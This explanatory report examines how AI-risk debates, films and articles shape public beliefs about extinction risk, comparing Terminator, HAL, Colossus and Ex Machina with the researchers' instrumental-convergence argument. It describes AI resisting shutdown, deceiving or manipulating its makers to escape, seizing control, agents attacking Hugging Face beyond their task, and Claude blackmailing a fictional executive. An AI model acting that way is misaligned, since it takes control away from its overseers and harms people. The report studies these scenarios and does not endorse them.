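The Soho Forum, another debate series, counts votes better, using an app that throws out the votes of anyone who doesn't vote both before and after the debate. Its director, Gene Epstein, is still cautious about the results. In *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*, he points out that people can lie in the first vote to create a swing in the second. He treats any margin below five points as a tie and says the vote is mainly there to add "a little extra drama".

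### An hour with one advocate

More is known about the audience that heard Nate Soares speak at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. He argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity, then talked with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, for about 35 minutes and took audience questions for another 13. Kestin was a moderator, not an opponent, but he raised counterarguments he had collected beforehand. One was that language models may be better placed than other kinds of AI to understand human goals because they learn from human writing.

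Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the debate for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people came, and the researchers could match both questionnaires for 89 of them. The main question, on the probability of an existential catastrophe, used the wording of the 2023 survey of AI researchers but added the assumption that companies go on developing AI largely unimpeded.

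The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this may exaggerate the shift. People chose between seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and each answer counts as the midpoint of its range, so a person who went from 59% to 61% would appear to have jumped 20 points. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one.

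Most of the movement came from people who were new to the subject:

| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Stayed | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing at all. The drop among the experts comes from two people, so it may well be chance.

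People also became surer of their answers. The share who were "very" or "completely" confident rose from 17% to 28%, and average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Average confidence rose most, by 0.80, among those who had heard only a little before. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

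This is good evidence that the people in that room became more worried during the event, but much weaker evidence about anyone else. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "everyone dies" in its title, and their starting median was ten times that of the AI researchers. About half of the attendees are missing from the results. There was no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study. The survey was anonymous, but as the paper acknowledges, people who have just listened to an argument for high risk may feel some pressure to report a higher number.

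The breakdown by familiarity also has a weakness. The researchers waited until after the event to ask people how much they had known "before today". Someone whose opinion had just changed a lot might decide in hindsight that they hadn't known much.

### Did the newcomers learn something?

The newcomers may have shifted more because they learned the most. Someone who has already read Soares's arguments has taken them into account, so hearing them again shouldn't change their estimate much. The groups began with similar estimates and moved apart only during the evening, as this explanation predicts. Kestin and Soares also found that people whose estimates rose tended to grow more confident, though the correlation was only 0.29. They take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs.

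But one-sided exposure would produce the same results. Newcomers know fewer objections, so a good speaker for any position should move them most and leave them feeling surer. Kestin's questions helped, but a moderator who raises an objection and moves on is a much weaker opponent than LeCun, who believes the objection and would have kept pressing it. The paper suggests that the experts were better able to use the counterarguments, in which case the newcomers heard both sides but could properly weigh only one.

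The study can't settle the matter because nobody asked the audience to explain an argument. Researchers could settle it by randomly assigning newcomers to hear Soares alone, a sceptic alone, or the two together, and then asking everyone for the best argument on each side. If the sceptic's listeners became calmer by as much as Soares's became more alarmed, and both groups felt more confident, then the rise in confidence at Harvard would reflect little more than who was speaking. If people who heard both speakers could explain both sides, they would have learned something even if their estimates didn't change.

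### Voting the challengers out

Doom Debates is an online show in which the host, Liron Shapira, argues with guests about whether AI will destroy humanity. Shapira thinks it probably will. Shapira (2026) gives a transcript of an episode recorded on 6 June 2026 at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley. The episode borrowed the format of "Surrounded", a popular series by the media company Jubilee. One person sits in the middle and defends a claim against a line of challengers. Each claim gets 15 minutes. Everyone in the audience has a flag, and when half the flags are up, the producer calls the next challenger.

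Shapira defended three claims, that "godlike" artificial superintelligence is coming soon, that nobody will align the first such systems, and that the outcome would be lethal even if somebody did. The opening challenger argued that training such a system might take more electricity than the world has. Shapira replied that a human brain runs on 20 watts, so machines should become far more efficient, and that current trends pointed to this happening quickly. The challenger didn't expect it before 2032. Shapira said that 2032 counted as soon, which usefully showed the audience that the dispute was about a word, and the flags went up after less than three minutes. When a later challenger asked what "soon" meant, Shapira said that even 2050 would be "pretty soon", and the two found that they mostly agreed.

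The format did worse when the disagreement was deeper. Shapira argued that developers judge an AI mainly by its behaviour, so it may learn to look aligned the way a student learns to cheat on a test. A challenger called Ishan replied that a new model starts out blank, with no built-in wish to harm anyone, and that when it misbehaves, its makers probably trained it to by accident. Shapira answered that nobody could have pointed to any life on Earth five billion years ago, yet self-copying life was coming, and that self-copying superintelligent programs may likewise be coming now. Ishan said that such a claim needs evidence, and saw none that AI naturally tends towards killing people. Shapira had just started to reply when the producer announced that the flags were up.

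Ishan had asked for what an undecided listener would need, but the audience's votes ended the exchange before Shapira answered. Shapira returned to self-copying programs with the next challenger, but by then the debate had moved to a different objection, that future AI would consist of teams of agents whose messages people could read.

The flags can't show why people wanted to move on. They might have found the challenger confused, heard the point before, or, as Shapira told them, disliked the direction of his own replies. In every case, the challenger was the one who left. Viewers hear a wide range of objections, each only briefly, while Shapira has the whole session to develop one position.

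### What wins, and what listeners take in

An audience with flags rewards whoever can hold its attention for another minute, while the votes at Intelligence Squared reward something closer to persuasion. Two teams of researchers have used Intelligence Squared transcripts to work out what persuasion involves there, but none of this work is about AI in particular.

In *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (2016), Zhang, Kumar and colleagues studied 108 debates. They looked for words that one side introduced during the open discussion and the other side then used at least twice, and found about ten per debate. Winners took up more of their opponents' points than losers did, usually to attack them. In a debate about whether millennials stand a chance, for example, one team said that millennials had an advantage as "digital natives", and the winning team replied that people from the previous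 generation had founded the companies that made them digital natives. Winners also got more laughter during the discussion.

In *Winning on the Merits*, Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) asked whether an argument's content matters or only its style. Their model picked the winner in 66% of 118 debates using only features of the speakers' language, such as questions, pronouns and emotional words. Adding an estimate of how strong each side's topics were raised this to 74%. Winners used strong topics 59.5% of the time, compared with 54.5% for losers. The model learned which topics were strong partly from who won, so "strong" here means persuasive, not necessarily true. But people who rated the topics without knowing the results also rated more of the winners' topics as strong (44.4%, compared with 30.1% of the losers').

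So content does seem to help, though less than it would in a contest of pure reason. It may help less when the arguments are unfamiliar. Von Wendt suspected that the sceptics did well in Toronto because everybody already knows that people have always been afraid of new technology, whereas the case for AI risk takes some background to follow. Von Wendt supported the losing side and calls this explanation highly speculative. One reader of the post who had watched the debate thought that Tegmark's arguments were the weak ones.

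Some signs suggest that debates help people follow an argument. When winners take up their opponents' points, the audience at least hears claims and replies side by side, which it can't get from a pair of cards. Robert Rosenkranz, who founded Intelligence Squared US, told Drutman that he often met people who had voted the same way twice but were surprised to find the other side's arguments respectable. These people count as unmoved in the vote. The reader who thought little of Tegmark came away somewhat closer to Bengio's view, because the sceptics had said only things the reader already knew and agreed with.

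These are anecdotes, and neither team of researchers tested what listeners understood. A mistake about the Toronto debate suggests that they may miss a lot. Von Wendt watched it closely enough to draw up a table of each speaker's position on nine questions, and recorded Bengio as putting the risk of an existential catastrophe at 10% to 50%. Bengio wrote in to explain that the figure was the chance of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop.

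## What danger do AI films show, and how does it compare with what researchers argue?

Far more people have seen *The Terminator* than have heard a debate about AI risk. Nadworny, Brumfiel and Detrow (2026) discussed Hollywood's killer machines on American public radio in *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*, twelve days after Jacob Coxon's resignation put extinction in the headlines. Detrow took the lesson of the *Terminator* films to be that if people give an AI too much power, it will seize control and come to kill them. Many worried researchers would accept something like that conclusion, but they reach it by different reasoning from most screenwriters, and the reasoning affects which precautions might work.

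### What AI is usually like in fiction

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. They sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: people live much longer | Inhumanity: people lose their identity |
| Ease: nobody has to work | Obsolescence: nobody is needed |
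| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people no longer need each other |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people |

The two sides of each pair differ in whether people stay in control. For example, a machine that does all the work is a blessing only while people control it, and becomes a threat if they lose that control. Uprising is the fear closest to existential risk, although obsolescence resembles the route to it that Max Tegmark described before the Toronto debate, in which AI outcompetes people.

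The categories show the range of stories but not how common each kind is. The Royal Society's 2018 report *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* found that popular stories tend to give AI a human-like body and to be either wildly optimistic or melodramatically gloomy. It also describes an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, in which control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI. Most of the report summarises workshop discussions among some 150 experts, so it is more informed opinion than measurement. It also covers only the English-speaking West. Japanese stories usually give AI a body too, but the machine is more often a friend or a tool than a servant.

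*Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* (Baker, 2024) applies Cave and Dihal's categories to well-known films, including *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina*. Studying individual films this way can show which ideas filmmakers have expressed about AI, but not what the average AI film is like.

### An argument that needs no villain

The research argument goes roughly like this:

1. Somebody builds a system that is very good at making plans and carrying them out.
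2. Its goal is not quite what people wanted, because it is hard to specify everything they care about.
3. Whatever the goal is, more money, computers and influence will probably help the system to reach it, and being switched off won't.
4. If the system can outwit people, it will get what it needs, and they won't be able to take back control.

The third step is the point Yoshua Bengio made before the Toronto debate. Researchers call it instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims. Suppose a system's only goal is to discover antibiotics, and it expects to find 100 if it keeps running. If there is a 30% chance that its owners will switch it off before it starts, it can expect to find only 70. Disabling the switch would bring the expected number back to 100, so the system has a reason to do it even if it doesn't fear death or dislike its owners.

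The weak point in this argument is the word "only", because a system that also treated disobeying its owners as a loss worth 50 antibiotics would leave the switch alone. Optimists such as Yann LeCun expect engineers to get this right, while pessimists doubt that anyone can do it reliably for a system cleverer than the people testing it.

### Six films compared with the argument

| Film | What the machine wants | Why it turns harmful | How it gains power | How the story ends |
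|---|---|---|---|---|
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | HAL wants to complete a space mission | The astronauts plan to disconnect it | It already runs the ship | An astronaut disconnects it |
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | Colossus wants to prevent war | People stand in its way | The US government gives it nuclear missiles | It rules the world |
| *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2* (1991) | Skynet wants to survive | It sees people as a threat | The US military puts it in charge of strategic defence | People beat its robots, and in the second film they destroy the research behind it |
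| *Her* (2013) | Samantha wants to learn and grow | She outgrows her user and breaks his heart | Her abilities grow quickly | She leaves, along with the other AI systems |
| *Ex Machina* (2014) | Ava wants to get out | Her maker keeps her locked up | She wins a young programmer's trust | She escapes and leaves him trapped |

*Colossus* fits the argument best. In the film, an American defence computer gets sole control of the country's missiles. It sits deep inside a mountain, with its own reactor and a radioactive moat to keep attackers out. Its purpose is to prevent war, and it keeps pursuing that goal after its makers want it to stop. It demands a link to its Soviet counterpart, and when the two governments cut the link, each computer launches a missile. Later it plans a bigger computer complex on Crete, which would displace the island's 500,000 people. It offers humanity "the peace of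 plenty and content, or the peace of unburied dead." War ends and most people survive, but nobody had told Colossus to care about freedom, and people lose control of their future, apparently for good.

HAL's goal goes wrong in a different way. The film leaves HAL's motives unclear, but Arthur C. Clarke's novel explains that HAL must report information accurately and has orders to hide the mission's true purpose from the two astronauts who are awake. Either instruction would be harmless alone, but HAL can't obey both until it works out that it won't have to lie to the crew if they are dead. An engineer could learn from this, since no one involved wanted a dangerous computer.

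HAL resists being switched off for the reason given in the antibiotics example. The astronauts shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, but it reads their lips through the window. When one of them later asks to be let back into the ship, HAL refuses, saying the mission is too important to let him jeopardise it.

The pseudonymous blogger skluug, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the *Terminator* scripts to show that Skynet doesn't hate humanity, though critics often say it does. In the first film, a soldier from the future says that Skynet saw all people as a threat. In the second, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fights back. skluug suggests that people may be confusing Skynet with *The Matrix* (1999), in which a machine's agent gives a speech calling humanity a disease.

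This is a fair reading of Skynet's motive, but skluug goes too far in calling the plot a case of instrumental convergence. HAL protects itself in order to finish the mission, but in the first two *Terminator* films, viewers never learn what Skynet wants to stay alive for. Its wish to live seems to come with self-awareness. A viewer could easily conclude that AI is safe until it becomes self-aware, whereas the system that looks for antibiotics would disable its off switch without being aware of anything.

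*Ex Machina* is better on deception. Nathan, a technology tycoon, builds Ava and watches her on camera, but still misjudges what she will do. She persuades Caleb, the young programmer who has come to test her, that she cares about him. Geoff Brumfiel, the science correspondent in Nadworny and colleagues' discussion, finds it the most frightening of these films because viewers realise at the end that they never knew what she was thinking. He compares this with a recent attack on the AI company Hugging Face by about 1,200 AI agents. By his account, nobody had told the agents to break in, and they did so to carry out a task they had been given.

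Ava also gains power without being given weapons, by getting a person to open the doors. In *Colossus* and the *Terminator* films, governments have already armed the machines, so those films don't show how an unarmed machine could gain power. *Ex Machina* therefore gives a better answer to a sceptic who asks how a program on a company's servers could hurt anybody.

In *Her*, Theodore falls in love with Samantha, a voice on his phone and computer that is sold as an operating system. He later learns that she is talking to thousands of people at once and is in love with hundreds of them. Then she and the other systems leave, without any uprising. The film shows how quickly an AI might outgrow its users and the purpose they bought it for. But the systems take nothing that people need, which does not fit easily with the third step of the argument. Cave and Dihal's pairing of gratification and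 alienation describes the film better than uprising does.

### What the films get wrong

The human-like bodies may be the most misleading thing in these films. Skynet is software, but people remember the Terminator played by Arnold Schwarzenegger. Giving a machine a face also encourages viewers to guess its motives as they would a person's. They can understand Ava's wish to escape because anyone would want to get out of that building. Baker quotes Nick Bostrom's warning that treating superintelligence as if it were human is "a most fecund source of misconceptions". An AI with no interest in freedom might deceive its makers just as thoroughly if that helped it achieve another goal.

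The enemy is also usually too weak. A single astronaut stops HAL by pulling out its modules, and human resistance fighters eventually defeat Skynet. skluug points out that Skynet's machines never do anything particularly clever, and that the war is a roughly fair fight. *Don't panic about Skynet-style superintelligence*, from the British engineering institution IET, makes fun of a related cliché, in which a superintelligent machine blows a fuse when given a logical contradiction. An AI that could outwit humanity would have little reason to start a war it might lose, and could instead behave well until nobody was able to stop it.

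Colossus comes closer to this. Its makers secretly begin to disarm its missiles, and it gives no sign that it has noticed. Then it announces that it has been watching all along and detonates two of the missiles, killing thousands of people.

None of the six shows people gradually losing control, which is one of two ways Paul Christiano has said AI could end in catastrophe. In that scenario, institutions hand more and more decisions to systems that pursue easily measured targets, until people can no longer change course. The children's film *WALL-E* (2008), one of the films in WTOP News' *AI might be watching you* (2026), comes closer. Its humans live on a cruise ship in space, always looking at screens, and leave their thinking to computers. The autopilot keeps them there because it still obeys a centuries-old order never to return to Earth. At the end, though, the captain regains control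 by switching it off.

The films are also a poor guide to what experts think. In *Terminator 2*, Sarah Connor knows that Skynet is coming, but doctors have locked her up and her psychiatrist thinks she is deluded. The audience has already seen the future war, so it knows that the psychiatrist is wrong. In *Colossus*, the president calls the new computer "the perfect defense system" and soon turns out to be wrong. Doubters are included in these stories to be proved wrong. It would be difficult for a film to portray someone who thinks a catastrophe is possible but unlikely, because in the story the disaster either happens or it doesn't.

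### Why screenwriters prefer a villain

The Royal Society gives several reasons for these habits. Film and television need something to show, and audiences easily identify with a robot played by a human actor. Stories also work better with conflict, so it is much easier to make a frightening future engaging than a pleasant one where nothing goes wrong. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* quotes the researcher Beth Singler as saying that "dystopia can be fun".

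In the same article, Dihal describes Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people, as a storytelling device. Safety rules that fail in interesting ways are useful to an author but not to an engineer, who needs them to work. Dihal found it "slightly terrifying" that a US Navy report had referred to the laws.

Money makes the pattern harder to break, because studios approve new films based on the success of earlier ones. Lana Wachowski, who co-directed *The Matrix*, complained that "the system abhors originality". *Colossus* cost about $2 million and took only about $309,000 in the cinemas that the trade press tracked, while *Terminator 2* took about $520 million worldwide. The films differ in far more than how they portray AI, since *Terminator 2* starred Schwarzenegger and had a budget about fifty times larger. Still, a studio comparing those figures would not conclude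 that audiences wanted a more careful treatment of an AI's goals.

Filmmakers need disasters for their plots, so the number of films in which AI destroys the world is not evidence for or against the real danger. People sometimes imply that it is evidence against the danger when they dismiss a warning as science fiction.

### Is AI risk like *The Terminator*?

James Cameron, who directed both films, has no doubts about the comparison. "I warned you guys in 1984 and you didn't listen," he said, according to WTOP News. Many people who work on AI risk have spent years trying to avoid the comparison. The Royal Society found that many British news outlets preferred to illustrate AI safety coverage with the Terminator. In a 2018 interview that skluug quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that everyone on all sides was annoyed with journalists who put its picture on every article.

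Critics complain that the comparison misleads people about how AI could become dangerous. Sam Harris, interviewing Yudkowsky, called the idea that AI will become spontaneously malicious a "cartoon fear". Their other complaint is that the comparison invites ridicule. The journalist Kelsey Piper said in 2021 that science fiction had damaged work on AI risk, because people who hear the warning think of robots that loathe humanity and a lone time traveller, and dismiss the whole thing as ridiculous.

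skluug, who claims no relevant expertise, thinks that worried people should embrace the comparison. On this view the case for concern has two parts: people may build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. Both are in *The Terminator*, so the film gives newcomers a head start that experts shouldn't take away. Rogue AI is also one of the most popular plots there is, and skluug thinks campaigners are wasting that interest. Denying the likeness can backfire too. If someone says that the danger is nothing like *The Terminator* and then describes machines wiping out humanity, listeners may suspect that they have misunderstood or that the speaker is hiding something.

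skluug's best evidence is a mistake that another journalist made while arguing the opposite. Dylan Matthews wrote an article for Vox headlined "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." It drew on Christiano's two scenarios. In the second, AI systems seek influence because influence helps with almost any goal, and Matthews took this to mean influence over people's opinions. Christiano replied that controlling the military was a central example, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator". Christiano wondered whether Matthews had misread it because of the story he wanted to tell, or had chosen the story because of the misreading.

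The scripts support skluug's point about hatred, but they don't address Piper's, which was about what people think of when they hear "Terminator". If they picture a metal skeleton with a gun, it doesn't help much that Skynet's motives were quite sensible. Testing which answer works better would take an experiment on listeners, and neither side cites one.

The Royal Society suggests using a familiar film to introduce the subject and then correcting what the film gets wrong. A researcher might say that an AI could resist being switched off, as Skynet does, but that it wouldn't need to hate anyone or build robots, and that there might never be a war people could win. This tells the listener more than "it's nothing like *The Terminator*" and takes about as long to say.

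### Do killer robots distract from bias and surveillance?

Another objection to *The Terminator* is that it makes people worry about the wrong thing. The Royal Society warns that too much focus on implausible machines could distract from existing problems, such as biased decisions and the loss of privacy. These are harder to turn into a gripping story, because an algorithm that wrongly rejects one loan application in fifty gives a film no villain to show, and the people it harms may never find out.

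Reynolds (2023), in an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, found the same problem in the American military. In 2016, General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the US armed forces, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum" about how anyone would know what was in the mind of a machine that could kill. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators". Reynolds argues that such talk hides how militaries were already using AI in war, mostly to process data and help people choose targets.

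Work's remark also reverses the film's lesson. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet can start a nuclear war because the military has removed human decisions from strategic defence. Work worried that a rival might be first to let machines decide, since they would be faster even if their decisions were bad. Reynolds points out that this way of talking can make a quicker arms race look safer.

Reynolds shows how officials talk, but doesn't show that they would have paid more attention to targeting software if nobody had made *The Terminator*. Worry about one danger doesn't have to displace worry about another, as shown by the AI researchers who feared both extinction and misinformation. Fear can also be useful. Some participants in the Royal Society's workshops thought frightening stories about nuclear power had helped make its engineers take safety seriously.

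Films can also deal with surveillance. Baker includes *Minority Report* (2002), in which the police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed, based on predictions that may be wrong. The film raises many of the questions that critics ask about predictive policing software, although its predictions come from three psychics.

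## Do AI films and stories change what audiences believe?

Hollywood's version of AI differs from the one that worries researchers, but this affects public understanding only if audiences believe what they see. Psychologists call a change in beliefs or attitudes that comes from a story instead of an explicit argument "narrative persuasion". It is hard to test with AI films because a full-length film takes up a volunteer's evening and almost everyone has already seen killer robots on screen. Most experimenters have used something much smaller, such as a picture or a few headlines.

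### How a story might persuade

The usual explanation is transportation, a viewer's absorption in a story. Appel, Krause and colleagues measured it in *Meaning Through Fiction* by asking viewers whether they could picture themselves in the scene and whether the story had moved them. Psychologists think absorbed viewers argue less with what they are watching. Someone reading an article on how AI might deceive its makers can stop at each claim and think of objections, but someone watching Ava win Caleb's trust in *Ex Machina* is wondering whether she will escape, and the film never presents AI deception as a claim to dispute.

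Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, note that audiences often push back against a story's message, although the most immersed viewers are more likely to end up with beliefs that fit it. The setting may also matter. Appel and colleagues describe experiments in which people read a story and then took a quiz about the real world. Readers used information from the story in their answers even when it was wrong, but they relied on it less when the story had a fantastical setting. If films work the same way, a film about a time-travelling cyborg may give viewers fewer false beliefs about AI than a realistic drama about a technology company.

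Researchers often report the size of such effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread. Suppose people who saw a film are, on average, 0.2 standard deviations more worried about AI than people who didn't. A randomly chosen viewer would then be more worried than a randomly chosen non-viewer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the film had no effect. At 0.5 standard deviations, this would rise to about 64%. Even a reliable effect can therefore leave the two groups' answers largely overlapping.

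### Are science fiction fans more afraid of AI?

In spring 2020, Nader and colleagues surveyed 1,222 people in the United States, with quotas to match the population on age, education and gender. When they asked what AI can do, 624 people (51%) said it could replace human jobs, and 228 (19%) said it could take over the world. People who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe AI could take over the world.

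This is weaker evidence against an effect than it sounds. People may not know where their ideas came from. The survey also compares people who mention films with people who don't, but someone who names the news instead has probably seen *The Terminator* too.

Whether people found the films realistic mattered more than whether they used them as a source. The researchers report that those who found AI in entertainment realistic were 1.3 times more likely to believe that AI could take over the world. That figure is an odds ratio, and the counts behind it are less striking. Of the 455 people who found the portrayals realistic, 108 (24%) believed a takeover was possible, compared with 33 of the 175 (19%) who found them unrealistic. The researchers treat the link as statistically significant, but a five-point gap between groups of this size could easily be chance.

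Even a much larger gap wouldn't show that films had caused the belief, because someone who already expects machines to take over has good reason to call a film about it realistic. Among people who were either optimistic or pessimistic about AI's future, 83% of those who found the portrayals realistic were optimistic, against 64% of those who didn't. Respondents may have been thinking of different films, as 54% thought *Her* was realistic but only 35% thought so of the *Terminator* series.

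Nader and colleagues also showed clips from *Terminator 2* to focus groups of students and staff at the University of Texas. Only one participant thought a doomsday was realistic, and added that it would look nothing like the film. This person expected a system that is brilliant in one way and extremely stupid in another to destroy the world by accident while trying to optimise some product. Researchers make a similar argument. The students came from the film and computer science departments, though, so some had probably learned about AI elsewhere.

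Surveying the same people twice can at least show whether the viewing or the attitude came first. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, tracked support for AI in a national sample of Americans from March to October 2020. Following technology news predicted a change in support. Watching science fiction did so only in combination with following technology news and talking about technology.

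One possible reason is that news coverage shapes how people interpret the films. During those months, 55% of news coverage of AI presented it as a source of social progress and 33% as a danger that might get out of control. A science fiction fan who often reads about AI helping doctors may come to see HAL as an exception. But respondents chose what to watch, and people who choose both science fiction and technology news differ from everyone else in many ways. Both surveys also predate ChatGPT, so most respondents had never talked to an AI that could hold a conversation.

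### Reminders and pictures

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and opponents of the ban accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to frighten the public. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether science fiction has this effect and summarised the results for Good Authority, a political science site. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which hit films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered these questions before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons and half afterwards, so only the first group had just been reminded of the films when they gave their opinion. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" in the survey made people more hostile to them.

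Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if the film questions came first. The link with viewing is only a correlation, but the effect of question order is experimental evidence that a reminder can influence devoted fans. Few respondents mentioned science fiction when explaining their fears in their own words. Carpenter and Young conclude that Americans dislike these weapons mainly because of what the weapons do.

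However, asking people about films is much weaker than showing them one. If decades of *Terminator* sequels had already made the whole country nervous about AI, a reminder might add nothing, and the experiment would show no effect from the reminder even though the films had a large one.

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, used actual pictures. Their experiment was part of a nationally representative survey of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each person one of four texts and one of four sets of images, which makes 16 combinations:

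| Text | Images |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| AI can make people safer and solve many problems | An Amazon smart speaker and the Siri logo |
| AI brings many dangers and could end humanity | Two friendly-looking real robots |
| Both statements | A Terminator with the Skynet logo, and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film |

Afterwards, participants said whether they supported developing AI, publicly funding it, or banning it. The team averaged the answers into a score from 0 to 4, where 4 is the most favourable to AI.

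The pictures alone had no clear effect, but the texts had a small one. People who read only the hopeful sentence averaged 2.59, and those who read only the frightening one averaged 2.41, a gap of 0.17 standard deviations. Neither group differed significantly from people who read no extra text, who averaged 2.50.

The pictures did matter in combination with the texts. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who got the hopeful sentence with the smart speaker and Siri, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who got the frightening sentence with Skynet and Ultron. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that a matching text guides how people interpret a picture. The half-point gap may not be due to the pictures alone, because the two groups also read opposite texts. They were also the extremes of 16 groups of about 120 people each, and comparing extremes tends to exaggerate a difference.

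A Terminator picture may do little to turn readers against AI if the article it illustrates is calm, which should give some reassurance to researchers who complain about such pictures on articles about AI safety. But the picture could still lead readers to think the danger comes from Terminator-like robots, even if their support for AI didn't change, and the survey had no question that would have detected this.

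### What a whole film can do

Appel and colleagues showed people a complete film, which is unusual. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot and Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief befriends the robot that looks after him, or *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), a comedy about a man who says he is building a time machine. The second film has no robots, but it is about as long, equally well rated and set in a similar near future. The students answered questions straight after the film and again about two weeks later.

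People who saw the robot film felt they had a much clearer idea of how a human-like robot could help old people. They scored a full point higher than the other group on a five-point scale, and the gap was still 0.97 points two weeks later. This is rare evidence that a single science fiction film can leave a lasting impression of a technology.

The film did not make the students noticeably keener to use such a robot. The difference in willingness was 0.16 points, and with so few people the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of a third of a point to a rise of two thirds. The study did find an indirect link. The film gave students a clearer idea of the robots, students with a clearer idea tended to feel that the robots fitted their own values, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. Only the first of these steps rests on random assignment, and the other two are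 correlations among the students' own answers.

Transportation, or absorption in a story, did not explain the results. Both groups were about equally absorbed in their films, scoring 5.18 and 5.21 out of 7, and controlling for each student's absorption left the findings virtually unchanged. The presence of a robot in only one of the films seems to have made the difference.

A clear idea can also be wrong. The students rated their own understanding, such as whether they could name several chores for a service robot, and nobody checked their answers against what real robots can do. A viewer of *The Terminator* might feel equally sure of how an AI would attack humanity. *Robot and Frank* shows a friendly robot, and Appel and colleagues expect that stories about dangerous technology might have more negative effects.

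In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris describe three experiments on dystopian stories. They found that the stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. They found no sign that the stories made people trust politics less or feel less able to influence it, which is the more familiar worry.

Jones and Paris studied dystopian fiction as a genre, so their result doesn't show that AI films in particular make violence easier to justify. Finding violence easier to justify is also very different from committing it. *Terminator 2* does have similar elements, since its heroes save the world by destroying a company's research. An experimenter could test the film's effect by showing it to half a group and then asking everyone whether sabotage can be justified.

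### Three frightening articles

The clearest evidence that one sitting can change opinions of AI comes from non-fiction. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", affects readers' opinions of it. Between January and May 2026, they asked American volunteers with no background in computer science about AI before and after each read a packet of three articles. Four of the packets were neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems, with or without human-like wording. The wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions.

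The researchers added a fifth packet, which they called "Doomsday", to check that their method could detect a change if there was one. It contained extracts from a survey of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and a report on an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude blackmailed a fictional executive. After reading it, the 97 people in this group took a dimmer view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The researchers compared this group only with its own earlier answers, but they also published the averages for the other packets, which serve as a useful comparison:

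| Average change on a five-point scale | Doomsday packet | The four neutral packets |
|---|---|---|
| How good AI is for society | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Confidence in safety testing | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Belief that humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.29 to −0.75 |

The comparison makes the first two results more convincing. Answering the same survey twice can't explain the drop, because people who read neutral articles moved slightly the other way.

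In the last row, fear of losing control appears to fall after people read frightening articles, probably because the questions asked afterwards were different and easier to disagree with. Scores fell in all five groups, but they fell least among the Doomsday readers. These readers may therefore have ended up more afraid than they would have been after a neutral packet, though Hou and colleagues did not test this and call the result for this group inconclusive.

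The articles contained arguments as well as alarming stories, and participants apparently took in some of the arguments. Hou and colleagues set nine multiple-choice questions on the reading, including one on what it means for an AI's goals to drift, and excluded anyone who got fewer than seven right. At least 97 of the 100 people in the Doomsday group passed. Passing only required them to recognise answers minutes after reading them, so it doesn't show that they could explain the argument to a friend or give a sceptic's reply, which the packet was not designed to teach.

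Volunteers who are paid $16.50 to read and have to pass a test will also concentrate harder than most people do with a magazine or a film, so the result is best read as the effect frightening material can have when people give it their full attention. Nobody checked whether the change lasted.

### Making a distant risk feel personal

Advocates often hope that a story will make a remote danger feel real. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The As-If Machine*, using AI to write stories about each participant's own life. The stories dealt with American science funding and attacks on satellites, so the results apply to AI risk only by analogy.

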